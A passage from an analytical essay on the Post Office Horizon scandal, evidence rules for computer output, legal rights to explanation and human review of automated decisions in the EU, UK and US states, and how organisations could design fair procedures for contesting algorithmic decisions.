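A single sub-postmaster with an unexplained loss looks careless or dishonest, but when hundreds report similar losses, the software becomes a more likely explanation. A group of 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office and obtained two High Court judgments from Mr Justice Fraser in 2019.

The first judgment, in March, concerned the contracts. Fraser held that under the older one, the Post Office had to prove that a loss resulted from the sub-postmaster's negligence, carelessness or error. It also had to help find the cause of a shortfall. He ruled that signing the branch accounts did not settle them if the sub-postmaster had disputed a figure through the helpline. These rulings removed much of the contractual basis for treating Horizon's figures as debts.

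In December he ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its successor, introduced in 2010, still had a significant number of bugs. He found that both versions could cause shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's records remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The claimants' expert had studied Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. No defendant in an ordinary theft trial could have paid for such an investigation.

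In 2021 the Court of Appeal considered 42 convictions and quashed 39. In those 39 cases Horizon's reliability had been essential to the prosecution, and the court found that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made a fair trial impossible. It upheld the other three because those prosecutions did not depend on Horizon in that way. Courts could make this distinction once they had the evidence.

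But examining cases one at a time was slow. Just over 100 appeals had succeeded before the government turned to legislation, according to a minister in a debate reported by Flinders in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*. That is about a tenth of the convictions the inquiry counted. Many people had pleaded guilty, wanted nothing more to do with the courts, or had died.

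The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without anyone examining the evidence in each case. Flinders puts the number at about 900. Ministers accepted that the law might clear some people who had stolen. That was reasonable, since the alternative was to leave many more innocent people convicted, but proper disclosure at the original trials would have made the choice unnecessary.

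The inquiry published the first volume of its final report, which mainly covers the harm to victims and their compensation, in July 2025. According to The Independent, Williams found that some senior people at the Post Office had known that the original Horizon could make errors. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that he also found that Fujitsu employees knew the system was "afflicted by bugs, errors and defects". Five more volumes will deal with how the scandal happened. In July 2026, Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was still some months from finishing them, partly because the law requires him to warn the people he criticises and consider their replies.

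### The case for keeping some presumption

Nearly every criminal trial now includes evidence from a computer. The Ministry of Justice points out that if section 69 returned unchanged, it could apply to text messages, emails and social media posts as well as accounting software. A prosecutor might have to prove that a phone was working properly even when everyone agrees who sent the message. Driving offences, which courts handle in large numbers, would become slower to prosecute, and a guilty driver could demand proof that the equipment worked without any real reason to doubt it.

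In 2024 the government cited this danger of delay as a reason not to change the law. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, replied that letting computer evidence "remain above the law" is all the more worrying if it is so pervasive, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. Her point shows why some reform is needed, but it doesn't answer the practical objection. A rule that answers it has to distinguish the outputs that need proof from those that don't.

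In its call for evidence, which ran from January to April 2025, the Ministry proposed that reform should cover material generated by software, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of automated fraud detection, but not material that a device merely records, such as photographs and messages. It put breathalyser readouts in the second group, which is odd, because a breathalyser calculates its reading from a measurement. A better reason for exempting breathalysers is that the models used for evidence need official approval. Horizon had no comparable approval.

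PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, proposes replacing the broad term "computer evidence" with three categories, which are rule-based or regulated systems, semi-automated technologies, and complex probabilistic AI. These categories help decide what kind of testing a system needs, but they would be a poor guide to how much, since Horizon followed fixed rules and still helped to convict hundreds of innocent people. The more useful questions are whether the other side can check the output independently and how much of the case rests on it.

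### Would the old rule have prevented the scandal?

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would bring back section 69. She argued that its repeal had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases, and that a lone defendant cannot inspect a large company's software, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

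Restoring the section would have again required the prosecution to start by showing that the computer was working, but this might not have been enough. The old test was easy to meet. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working. The Post Office could have called Jenkins as a witness, and he knew far more about Horizon than a store detective knows about tills. If the bugs had not been disclosed, a court would probably have found his evidence more than sufficient.

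Another reason for doubt is Capture, an earlier Post Office system that some branches used for their accounts in the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force. Patricia Owen was convicted in 1998 of stealing £6,000 after using Capture. Forensic investigators later found a "reasonable likelihood" that the software had caused shortfalls for which its users were blamed. Flinders reported in 2026 that Owen's family was still waiting for the Court of Appeal to decide whether her conviction was unsafe. If the court finds that it was, section 69 will have been in force during at least one similar miscarriage of justice.

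Chakrabarti returned in March with a more flexible amendment. It would have abolished the presumption and allowed a court to admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Rules of court would have had to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge such evidence.

The exemption for unchallenged evidence answers much of the practical objection, because undisputed text messages would need no proof, but it also weakens the amendment. Hamilton pleaded guilty under an agreement not to blame Horizon, so a test that applies only when evidence is challenged would not have helped her. The amendment could have protected people like her only if the new rules made the prosecution disclose known faults before defendants decided how to plead.

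India has kept a stricter approach for bank records. Its parliament passed a bill in August 2026 that requires digital records to come from a system that was working properly, or whose faults did not affect the record (Hindustan Times, *Case involving bank records*, 2026). A bank officer must also sign a certificate. This makes someone answerable for the record, but an officer without access to the supplier's error log may honestly certify a faulty system.

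A duty to hand over existing fault reports, audits and records of changes would address the problem more directly. It would cost less than proving a whole system sound, since a well-run supplier keeps these documents anyway. An independent expert could then decide whether a known fault might explain the disputed figure. CILEX's *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), a response from the professional body for legal executives, predicts the courts would soon settle what proof they need and the burden would shrink as lawyers adjusted. That seems plausible for widely used systems, because the same documents could be used in many trials.

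### The state of reform

The proposals had support from several parties. Parallel Parliament records that Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservatives in March 2026, said the need to remove the presumption was now clear. Lord Arbuthnot, who had long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, met the justice minister, Baroness Levitt. He left the meeting believing that she meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, instead of through the bill.

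He told the House that a letter from her had described stricter requirements abroad. France requires digital evidence to be reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He said these requirements had not stopped their criminal courts from functioning. Chakrabarti then withdrew the March amendment, as she had the February one, trusting the minister to continue the work, according to Parallel Parliament. The bill became the Victims and Courts Act on 8 May 2026, according to UK Parliament.

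New procedural rules could improve disclosure quickly and would be easier to revise as software changes. But they may not be able to abolish the presumption, and a defendant will still depend on the prosecution to know about faults and report them. How much the rules help will depend on whether they make prosecutors ask the software's supplier for its error records even when the defence has not identified a bug.

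According to Parallel Parliament, Arbuthnot also asked the minister to pursue changes to the rules for civil cases. The Ministry's call for evidence covered only criminal proceedings. The Post Office sued Castleton for a debt and never prosecuted him, so under a reform confined to the criminal courts he would still have had to prove that the accounts he had signed were wrong.

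## Legal rights to an explanation, human review and appeal

Sub-postmasters had to contest Horizon's figures under general contract and evidence law. Newer laws give people rights specifically because software played a part in a decision about them.

The caseworker who signed the rent fund's refusal relied on the tenant's score and did not take in her letter about a new job. Because a person signed the refusal, a right that covers only automated decisions may not help the tenant. Suppose the same thing happens to her in the European Union, in Britain and in two American states.

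### What the EU's AI Act gives her

The AI Act sets strict requirements for *high-risk* systems, many of which are listed by use in Annex III. The list includes systems that public authorities use to judge who qualifies for essential benefits, so it would probably cover the fund's score. The Act calls the company that develops a system its *provider* and the organisation that uses it, here the fund, its *deployer*.

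Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it, such as caseworkers, understand its limits, interpret its output and override it (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe the article's explicit reference to automation bias as a duty on providers to enable awareness of it.

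That aim is so modest that a warning printed above the score might satisfy it. A caseworker with thirty files to close could read the warning every morning and still approve every recommendation from the software. The European Commission's *Article 26* could help more, because it requires the fund, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If "support" includes enough time, the fund may have to give her fewer files.

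Neither article requires the caseworker to examine the tenant's application before signing. The Act sets stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although police and border authorities can be exempt.

Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them, so the tenant has a right to notice even though a caseworker signs the decision. The fund could probably comply with a sentence on the application form, and it need not disclose the score. But the notice would at least tell her that there is a system to ask about, which patients whose insurers used nH Predict often did not know.

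Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. After that, the fund may have lawfully deleted them, so the tenant should ask soon.

### An explanation without a new decision

The European Commission's *Article 86* contains the right that best fits her case. It applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Here too, the right applies even if a human signed the decision. The fund must give her clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

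Article 86 does not require anyone to review her file again or make a new decision. The fund could reply that she scored 31, that it refuses nearly everyone who scores under 40, and that the software used her income over the past year. That would be a good explanation, but she would still have no grant. The article also sets no deadline for the reply and leaves the refusal in force while she waits.

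To get a review, she needs some other law, such as her country's ordinary rules on appeals against public bodies, and those rules usually set time limits. If her limit is 28 days and the explanation takes six weeks to arrive, she has to appeal before she knows what went wrong.

An explanation could still win her case if it arrives in time. Once she learns that the software used last year's income, she can point out that it missed her new job. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), an Austrian government manual for businesses, says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The words "clear and meaningful" support that reading, but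 a deployer could describe the system's role at length without mentioning which data it used.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. If the fund relied on the score so heavily that the score itself counted as an automated decision, as in the SCHUFA case, the tenant would use the GDPR instead. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect. Article 86 should matter most in cases the GDPR does not cover, where an official exercised some real judgement but the score still influenced the result.

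### When the European rights apply

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (8 July 2026) postponed Articles 14 and 26, which will now apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These amendments are separate from the proposal to rewrite the GDPR's Article 22.

The amendments did not postpone Article 86, so on its face the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. A deployer has two arguments that it does not yet apply. The first is that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act, so no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

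The other argument, which seems stronger, is that the duty to explain does not cover older systems. If a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed rules start, the amended Act applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Any system the fund could be using today is already on the market. Read literally, the exception frees operators of such systems from the whole Act, including the duty to explain, except for its list of banned practices. The exception does not cover certain large EU databases.

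Public authorities and their suppliers must bring such systems into line by 2 August 2030, even if the systems are unchanged. A private landlord or lender with an old, unchanged system has no such deadline. According to the amendments' preamble, new copies of an old model are also exempt, so a company could sell the same scoring software in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. A tenant refused in 2026 would therefore do better to rely on the GDPR and her country's appeal rules than on the AI Act.

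The amendments also weakened the staff training duty, which already applies. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version from 5 February 2026. The new rules are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so a refusal made in January 2026 falls under the old ones.

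Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations may now let software take most significant decisions alone. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The safeguards apply to a significant decision if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The fund would then have to tell the tenant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The reviewer can be another employee of the fund. The Act sets no deadline for the review and does not suspend the refusal, though ministers can add requirements, including on timing. They can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, which could make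 the test stricter or easier to satisfy.

Whether the tenant has these rights depends on what the caseworker did before signing. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes a similar case. A hiring manager weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. The ICO uses the example to show that one application may receive meaningful human involvement while another in the same process does not. On that reasoning, the tenant's refusal was automated even though a caseworker signed it.

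When each decision is judged separately, an office can't rely on its average level of human involvement. If a fund's staff read the high-scoring applications carefully but clicked through the low-scoring ones, they would be involved mainly in decisions nobody has a reason to complain about. In *Automated decision-making*, an analysis for a law firm, Leiu (2026) interprets the draft as requiring a human to assess every decision, so spot checks would not be enough.

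The tenant would struggle to prove that her decision was automated. The fund makes the first judgement on this, and if it considers the caseworker's signature meaningful, it will not tell her about the safeguards. She doesn't know how long the caseworker spent on her file. She can request her personal data, but a signature and a date would prove little. Leiu says the draft also expects organisations to keep records of what the human did. A log showing that the caseworker closed the file after 40 seconds and never opened the letter would prove that the signature was not meaningful.

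The signature may also be the wrong place to check for human involvement. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that organisations may make this mistake if they misidentify the decision. In one of its examples, a hospital's software ranks incoming patients by urgency. Using that ranking to triage them is automated decision-making if no human is meaningfully involved, even though doctors will treat the patients later. If the fund's software sent low-scoring files to a queue where each gets two minutes, the sorting might itself be a significant decision.

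If the safeguards apply, the tenant can ask for a person to review her refusal. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this human intervention, which comes after the decision, from human involvement in making the decision. It says neither may be tokenistic. If a second employee looked only at the score of 31 and confirmed the refusal, the review would have the same fault as the original decision.

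A tenant whose caseworker did read the letter still has some protection. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from London's local-government technology office (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that decisions outside these rules are often subject to human review and transparency duties under other law. She could also use the fund's complaints procedure or any ordinary appeal.

### Different tests in the same British Act

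The Act has different rules for the police and the intelligence services. The police can withhold the safeguards if, for example, applying them would prejudice an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect gets this review without asking for it, even if they never learn of the decision, whereas the tenant has to know about her right and use it.

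For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. By that test, the decision to refuse the tenant would not be entirely automated, because the caseworker could have rejected the score, even though she didn't consider doing so.

The regulator has not finalised its guidance on the general test. Its consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that it planned to publish a final version that summer. By then it also had a legal duty to write a code of practice. Courts will have to take the code into account, but it is not expected to take effect until 2027. The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and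 automated decisions as forthcoming, so the March draft was probably still its most detailed reading of the law.

### Colorado and California

The United States has no general federal right to human review of automated decisions, but some states have their own rules. Colorado and California set different conditions for when theirs apply. Both states' rules apply mainly to businesses, so suppose that the tenant loses her flat and applies to a large letting company. The company's own software gives her a low score, and an employee signs the refusal.

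Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which the governor signed in May 2024, covers AI systems that make consequential decisions, including decisions about housing, or are a "substantial factor" in making them. A factor is substantial if an AI system generated it, it assists in making the decision, and it can alter the outcome. The letting company's score meets that definition whether or not the employee thought about it.

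Under the 2024 text, the company would have to tell the applicant the main reasons for the refusal, including how the system contributed and to what degree. It would also have to let her correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. This goes further than Article 86, because the company would have to consider her case again. But the bill set no deadline for deciding the appeal, and only the state's attorney general could enforce it.

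Colorado's legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and lawmakers continued to work on a replacement. The 2024 text may therefore not apply to an applicant's case, and she would need to check which version was in force on the date she was refused.

Regulations from California's privacy agency apply more narrowly, covering only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Businesses already using such technology must comply from 1 January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An employee who signed without opening the file would not meet these conditions, so the regulations would apply.

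The company would have to notify the applicant before using the software and, on request, explain the software's logic and how it led to the refusal. It would also have to let her opt out of the automated decision or, in many cases, offer an appeal to a human who can overturn it. An earlier draft covered software that was a key factor in a human's decision, as Colorado's bill did, but the agency dropped that wording after businesses objected.

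California legislators have also tried to stop employers from dismissing workers based on software alone. Such a ban does little to protect a worker whose manager approves whatever the software recommends, unless the law specifies what the manager must do before approving a dismissal.

None of these American or European rules automatically suspends a decision while someone disputes it. Suspending a refusal would do little for the tenant, because she would still not have the grant and would need a provisional payment. Suspension would help her much more against the fund's demand for £400, since she could keep the money during the dispute.

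### Which trigger works better

Suppose the rent fund refuses 1,000 tenants, and an observer knows exactly how it reached each refusal. The table shows how many refusals each trigger would cover.

| How the fund reached the refusal | Number | No opportunity for a human to intervene | No meaningful human involvement | Substantial influence of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software refused automatically | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
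| A caseworker signed without judging | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| A caseworker judged, and the score tipped the balance | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| A caseworker judged and would have refused anyway | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals covered | 1,000 | 100 | 700 | 900 |

A right limited to decisions that no human could influence does not cover the 600 tenants whose caseworkers signed without judging the case. The test of meaningful involvement covers them in principle. But if the fund treats every signature as meaningful involvement and nobody can prove otherwise, the number of tenants covered in practice falls from 700 to 100.

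The main argument for a narrower trigger is that, like Article 22, it rewards offices whose staff read the files. A wide trigger puts the same duties on an office whether or not it pays for careful reading. A narrow trigger also keeps costs down, and people may read notices more carefully if they don't receive one with every decision. Its weakness, which Article 22 shares, is that an office can save money by pretending that its staff use their own judgment.

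Under a wide trigger, the tenant only has to show that the fund used the score and that the score could have affected the result, not what the caseworker was thinking. But it is harder to separate the 200 refusals that happened because of the score from the 100 that would have happened anyway. Someone has to work out what the caseworker would have done without the score, and the caseworker may not know. Colorado's wording, "capable of altering the outcome", avoids some of this difficulty, but it could cover all 1,000 refusals, including those where the score made no difference.

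The narrower test would be better if the law treated a refusal as automated unless the organisation's records showed that someone had examined the file. The tenant would then not need evidence that only the fund holds. Staff could still tick a box to say they had read a letter when they had not, so the records would have to include something harder to fake, such as a sentence on how the letter affected the decision.

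The choice of trigger matters less for review if people can appeal whether or not software was involved, as American Medicare patients can. The tenant complains that nobody considered her new job, which is a good reason to look at her file again whether the software, the caseworker or both were at fault. A wide trigger seems better for notice and explanation, because the fund can easily tell her about the score and she can't challenge its influence if she doesn't know it was used.

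## How to build a challenge procedure that people who complied can use

Laws that let people contest automated decisions usually leave the details of the procedure to the organisations that make the decisions. If the rent fund designs its procedure for people who refuse to pay, it may treat a tenant's case as closed once she has paid the £400 it demanded.

Lyons and colleagues outlined a procedure based on 65 submissions to a 2019 Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The organisation tells the person about the decision and the right to contest it, explains the decision, and offers a way to request a review. The review ends in a new decision, which the person can also contest, until no further appeal is available. None of the submissions described how someone would request the review. Most came from businesses and academics, so they are weak evidence of what people in the tenant's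 position need.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises a distinction that the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban draw between *contestation rules* and *contestation standards*. A rule fixes the notice, the time limits and the form of a complaint in advance. Under a standard, people may contest a decision, but whoever applies the standard later decides the procedure. Standards adapt more easily to new systems, but a rule is safer for someone facing a demand for payment, because she can find out what rights she keeps before she pays.

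### Notice and reasons

The fund's letter should say that software helped produce the demand and that the tenant can dispute it whether or not she pays. The payment form could have one box for "I accept that I owe this" and another for "I am paying to avoid a penalty, and I dispute this". If she ticks neither, the fund should record only that it received £400.

Under this rule, neither paying nor signing the fund's standard form counts as consent to the decision, because someone who pays on time should never have weaker rights than someone who doesn't. The rule makes the fund's accounts less certain, since the fund may have to return money it has received. But it can still allow settlements. If a tenant knows the reasons for the demand and agrees to pay £200 to end a real dispute, both sides have given something up, and the fund should be able to rely on the agreement.

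The reasons have to be specific enough for her to answer. "Our system identified an overpayment" gives her nothing to dispute. "You moved out on 3 May, but we paid your rent until 31 May" lets her reply that she moved out on 31 May. Lyons and colleagues warn that an organisation could word an explanation to discourage challenges. The fund could test for this by planting mistakes in sample letters and counting how many volunteers find them.

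The time limit for objecting should start on the day she receives the reasons, even if she has already paid. That way, the fund gains nothing by giving its reasons late.

### Data, and someone who can interpret it

The tenant also needs the records the software used and the log of what the caseworker did. An office may be tempted to delete a file once the debt is paid, so the procedure should require the office to keep it until her deadline to object has passed.

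A copy of the record is probably enough if the dispute is about a moving date, but if it is about how the software works, she may not understand the documents. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people in American public defence, which provides lawyers for defendants who can't afford one. They asked about forensic software, such as facial recognition, gunshot detection and programs that analyse mixed DNA samples.

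The defenders relied heavily on expert witnesses and technically trained colleagues to tell them which records to request, look for flaws in the outputs, and help explain those flaws to judges and jurors, who tended to accept the software uncritically. But few suitable experts were available and willing, and defence offices often lacked the money to hire their own.

DNA analysis shows why documents alone do little to help people challenge a result. The software used to analyse a sample compares how likely the evidence would be under two hypotheses, for example that the sample came from the defendant and two unknown people, or from three unknown people. An analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to the sample and enter that number. A lawyer could receive a complete report with the number printed on it and never realise that an analyst had estimated it, or that a different estimate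 might change the result.

Defenders also lack time. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost 75% of county public defender offices received more cases than the recommended maximum, and a 2019 report that some defenders in New Orleans had about seven minutes per client, which is too little time to check a DNA program.

The study reports the experience of one side in criminal cases and does not measure how often the software was wrong. Still, if trained lawyers struggle to use technical documents, a tenant without a lawyer will probably do worse. The fund can't pay for an expert in every £400 dispute, but it could commission one independent examination of its software and give the report to everyone who objects. If the examination cost £20,000 and 1,000 people used the report, that would be £20 per person.

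### An objection that costs little

If disputing the £400 demand takes a free form and £20 worth of time instead of £600, it is worthwhile for anyone with more than a one-in-twenty chance of winning. A tenant who ticks the box to pay under protest should not need to fill in another form, because the tick can count as the objection.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes easy filing, plain-language notice of people's rights, and support for those affected, since some people will not be able to object alone. Several submissions in the Australian consultation proposed letting advocates contest decisions on others' behalf and letting groups bring class actions. One, from Victoria's information commissioner, proposed extending the right to contest to people whom a system might affect in the future. A tenants' union could then challenge the fund's software before anyone had paid.

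*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the organisation operating the system should bear the burden of proof. This is sensible for anything in the organisation's own records. It is fair to ask the tenant for evidence of facts only she knows, such as a new job. But paying should not shift the burden to her, the way signing the accounts shifted it to sub-postmasters who disputed Horizon's figures.

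### Suspending harm that a refund cannot repair

If the fund suspends every disputed demand, people who owe money can delay paying it. If it suspends none, some people will suffer harm that no later refund can repair. Let *p* be the chance that the decision is wrong, *H* the irreparable harm from enforcing a wrong decision, and *D* the cost of delaying a right one. Suspension does more good than harm when

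*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

If one in five disputed demands is wrong, the irreparable harm must be more than four times the harm from delay. Taking £400 from a tenant with savings probably doesn't meet that threshold, because the fund can return the money with interest. Taking it from a tenant who would then miss her rent and lose her home probably does.

If she has already paid, the fund can't suspend the payment, but it can return the money provisionally under the same test. It should also hold back any further consequences, such as reporting her to a credit agency or barring her from new grants, so that paying doesn't leave her worse off than ignoring the demand would have.

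### A reviewer who decides before seeing the score

Lyons and colleagues ask what a human reviewer should review, which could be the data, how the software worked, or the whole decision afresh. If the software never received the tenant's evidence, checking that it followed its rules will not help her. The reviewer should therefore read the file, decide the case afresh and write down the result with reasons before opening the score, because a reviewer who sees the score first starts from an existing answer, as the Polish counsellors did. If the score then conflicts with the written result, the reviewer can look for something missed in the file, but should record a reason for any change.

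The reviewer should record a decision before learning that the tenant has paid or signed, because either act can look like an admission. A clerk could keep both facts out of the file until then.

National Australia Bank objected in the consultation that human review can introduce bias and that two people may decide the same case differently. The fund can measure this inconsistency by giving two reviewers the same 50 files. If they disagree on 15, the result of an appeal depends too much on who reviews it, and the fund needs clearer rules. Lyons and colleagues also mention a proposal to have a trusted third party's program check whether a decision was made correctly. The program might detect a misapplied rule while protecting trade secrets, but it would not detect whether the rule itself is unfair.

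Whoever reviews the case must be able to change the result. Abiri suggests that a company's appeal unit should be separate from the staff whose decisions it reviews, and that people should then be able to appeal to an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. The company should not be able to withhold records from the reviewers or choose which cases they hear.

### Setting out the dispute as arguments

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) proposes building the exchange of objections and replies into the system itself. Computational argumentation represents a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others, and calculates which ones stand. In a simple version, an argument stands if every argument attacking it has fallen, and it falls if an argument that stands attacks it. An argument that nothing attacks therefore stands.

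The paper uses the example of a lender whose rules refuse loans to people who have taken career breaks. A dispute over one refusal might go like this:

| Argument | Side | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A. Refuse the loan, because she took a career break | Lender | |
| B. The break was for training that her employer encouraged, so it should not count | Applicant | A |
| C. Nothing in the file shows that her employer encouraged it | Lender | B |
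| D. A letter from her employer shows that it did | Applicant | C |

Nothing attacks D, so it stands. C therefore falls, B stands and A falls, which removes the ground for refusing the loan. Without the letter, C would stand, B would fall and the loan would still be refused. The applicant can see exactly which piece of evidence she needs, which she could not learn from a bare reason such as "career break".

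The calculation cannot settle some disputes. Suppose the lender adds that its policy counts every break, whatever the reason. This argument and B attack each other, since the applicant says that training breaks should not count. The result then depends on who has the burden of proof. The applicant loses if the refusal stands until someone disproves it, but wins if the lender has to justify it.

Leofante and colleagues distinguish between contesting one output, contesting how the system reached it, and contesting the whole model. An applicant might contest only the refusal of her own loan, while a regulator might object that the lender's rule penalises everyone who has taken parental leave. Adding an exception for training and parental leave would help future applicants, and the lender could also use it to identify which earlier refusals to reopen.

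The proposal has not been tested as a complete system. The paper says considerable engineering work remains and reports no trial with applicants. The method is easiest to imagine for a lender with written rules. With an opaque model, argument A might not be the real reason for the refusal, so the applicant could refute it without affecting what caused the refusal. Someone still has to decide whether the employer's letter is genuine.

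### A deadline for the organisation

The fund has less reason to hurry once it has the tenant's money. Abiri calls for short, published time limits and argues that silence should not count as a denial, but does not say what should happen when an organisation misses its deadline.

If people won automatically whenever the fund fell behind, the fund would have a strong reason to reply, but it would also have to pay hopeless claims. A milder rule would make the fund return a disputed payment until it replied, and let a refused applicant go straight to an outside body. This would discourage delay without deciding who was right.

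### Restoring money and status

If the tenant wins, the fund should put her, as far as possible, where a correct decision would have left her. It should return her £400 with interest and reimburse any bank charges the payment caused. Her record should say that she never owed the money, because if it says "debt settled", another landlord or lender may still treat her as someone who fell into debt.

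The fund should also correct the information it gave to others, restore any right she lost to apply for grants, and remove the false debt from the data it uses to develop later scores. If she gave up her flat because of the demand, the fund probably can't get it back for her, and compensation is the closest remedy.

### Correcting cases that nobody challenged

An organisation can repay everyone who wins an appeal and still keep making the same mistake. For four years the Australian government used an automated system, now known as Robodebt, that compared welfare payments with tax returns and raised debts against recipients. The government had the burden of proving a debt, but it sent letters pressing people to prove they owed nothing.

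Some people appealed to a tribunal, which overturned debts because of faults in the system as a whole, but the government kept using the system. It conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refund payments only after a class action. Lyons and colleagues, who recount the case, note that many people never contested their debts and conclude that contestation should be the "last line of defence". They also cite the AI Now Institute's finding that governments have pointed to their appeals processes as a reason to resist oversight.

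An office can look for such faults itself by checking decisions that nobody disputed. In an invented example, a fund refuses 1,200 applications a month, 60 people appeal, and reviewers reverse 40 of the refusals. Auditors then reread 200 refusals chosen at random from all 1,200, without seeing the scores or knowing who appealed. They find that 30 were wrong, or 15%. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

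1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.05,

or about five percentage points either way.

| Basis of the estimate | Wrong refusals a month |
|---|---|
| Count only the reversals | 40 |
| Random audit | about 180 (120 to 240) |
| Apply the overturn rate to every refusal | 800 |

If all 40 reversals corrected real mistakes, about 140 other people a month were wrongly refused and got nothing. They make up about 12% of those who did not appeal, compared with 67% of those who did. Counting only the reversals therefore misses most of the errors, and assuming that two-thirds of all refusals are wrong greatly exaggerates them. Appeals in this example are useful for choosing which cases to examine, but unreliable for estimating the number of errors. Fewer reversals would not show that the fund was improving either, since it might only have made its appeal form harder to find.

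The audit can also show why refusals were wrong. Suppose 18 of the 30 wrong refusals resulted from overlooking a recent job. That is 9% of the sample, which suggests about 108 such mistakes a month. The fund could search its other refusals for letters about new jobs and reopen those cases without waiting for anyone to apply. If it found a similar fault in its repayment demands, it should refund everyone affected, including people who paid without protest.

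An organisation may prefer to settle a case before anyone finds the fault. Several of Jin and Salehi's interviewees complained that prosecutors and software companies withdrew software evidence once a judge had allowed the defence to examine it rigorously. Withdrawing the evidence could help that defendant, but it left the software's reliability unresolved for the next case. The fund should therefore have to record why it concedes an appeal. Abiri recommends a public register of appeals, outcomes and resulting rule changes, which would let outsiders check whether the fund acts on what it learns.

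### Scoring how contestable a system is

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Contestability Assessment Score for comparing systems. An organisation fills in a questionnaire on eight properties, including traceability (how well it keeps and shares logs) and adaptivity (whether the system can correct decisions and improve after feedback). The score is a weighted sum of the results, each divided by its maximum, and falls between 0 and 1. The paper's main example is a hospital system that looks for disease in chest X-rays.

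| Property | Weight | Result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |
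| Total | 1.00 | | 0.551 |

Only clinicians, not patients, can challenge this system's results, yet it gets a middling score of 0.551. A system that nobody could challenge would get zero for openness and ease, but could still score 0.81 overall if it got full marks on everything else.

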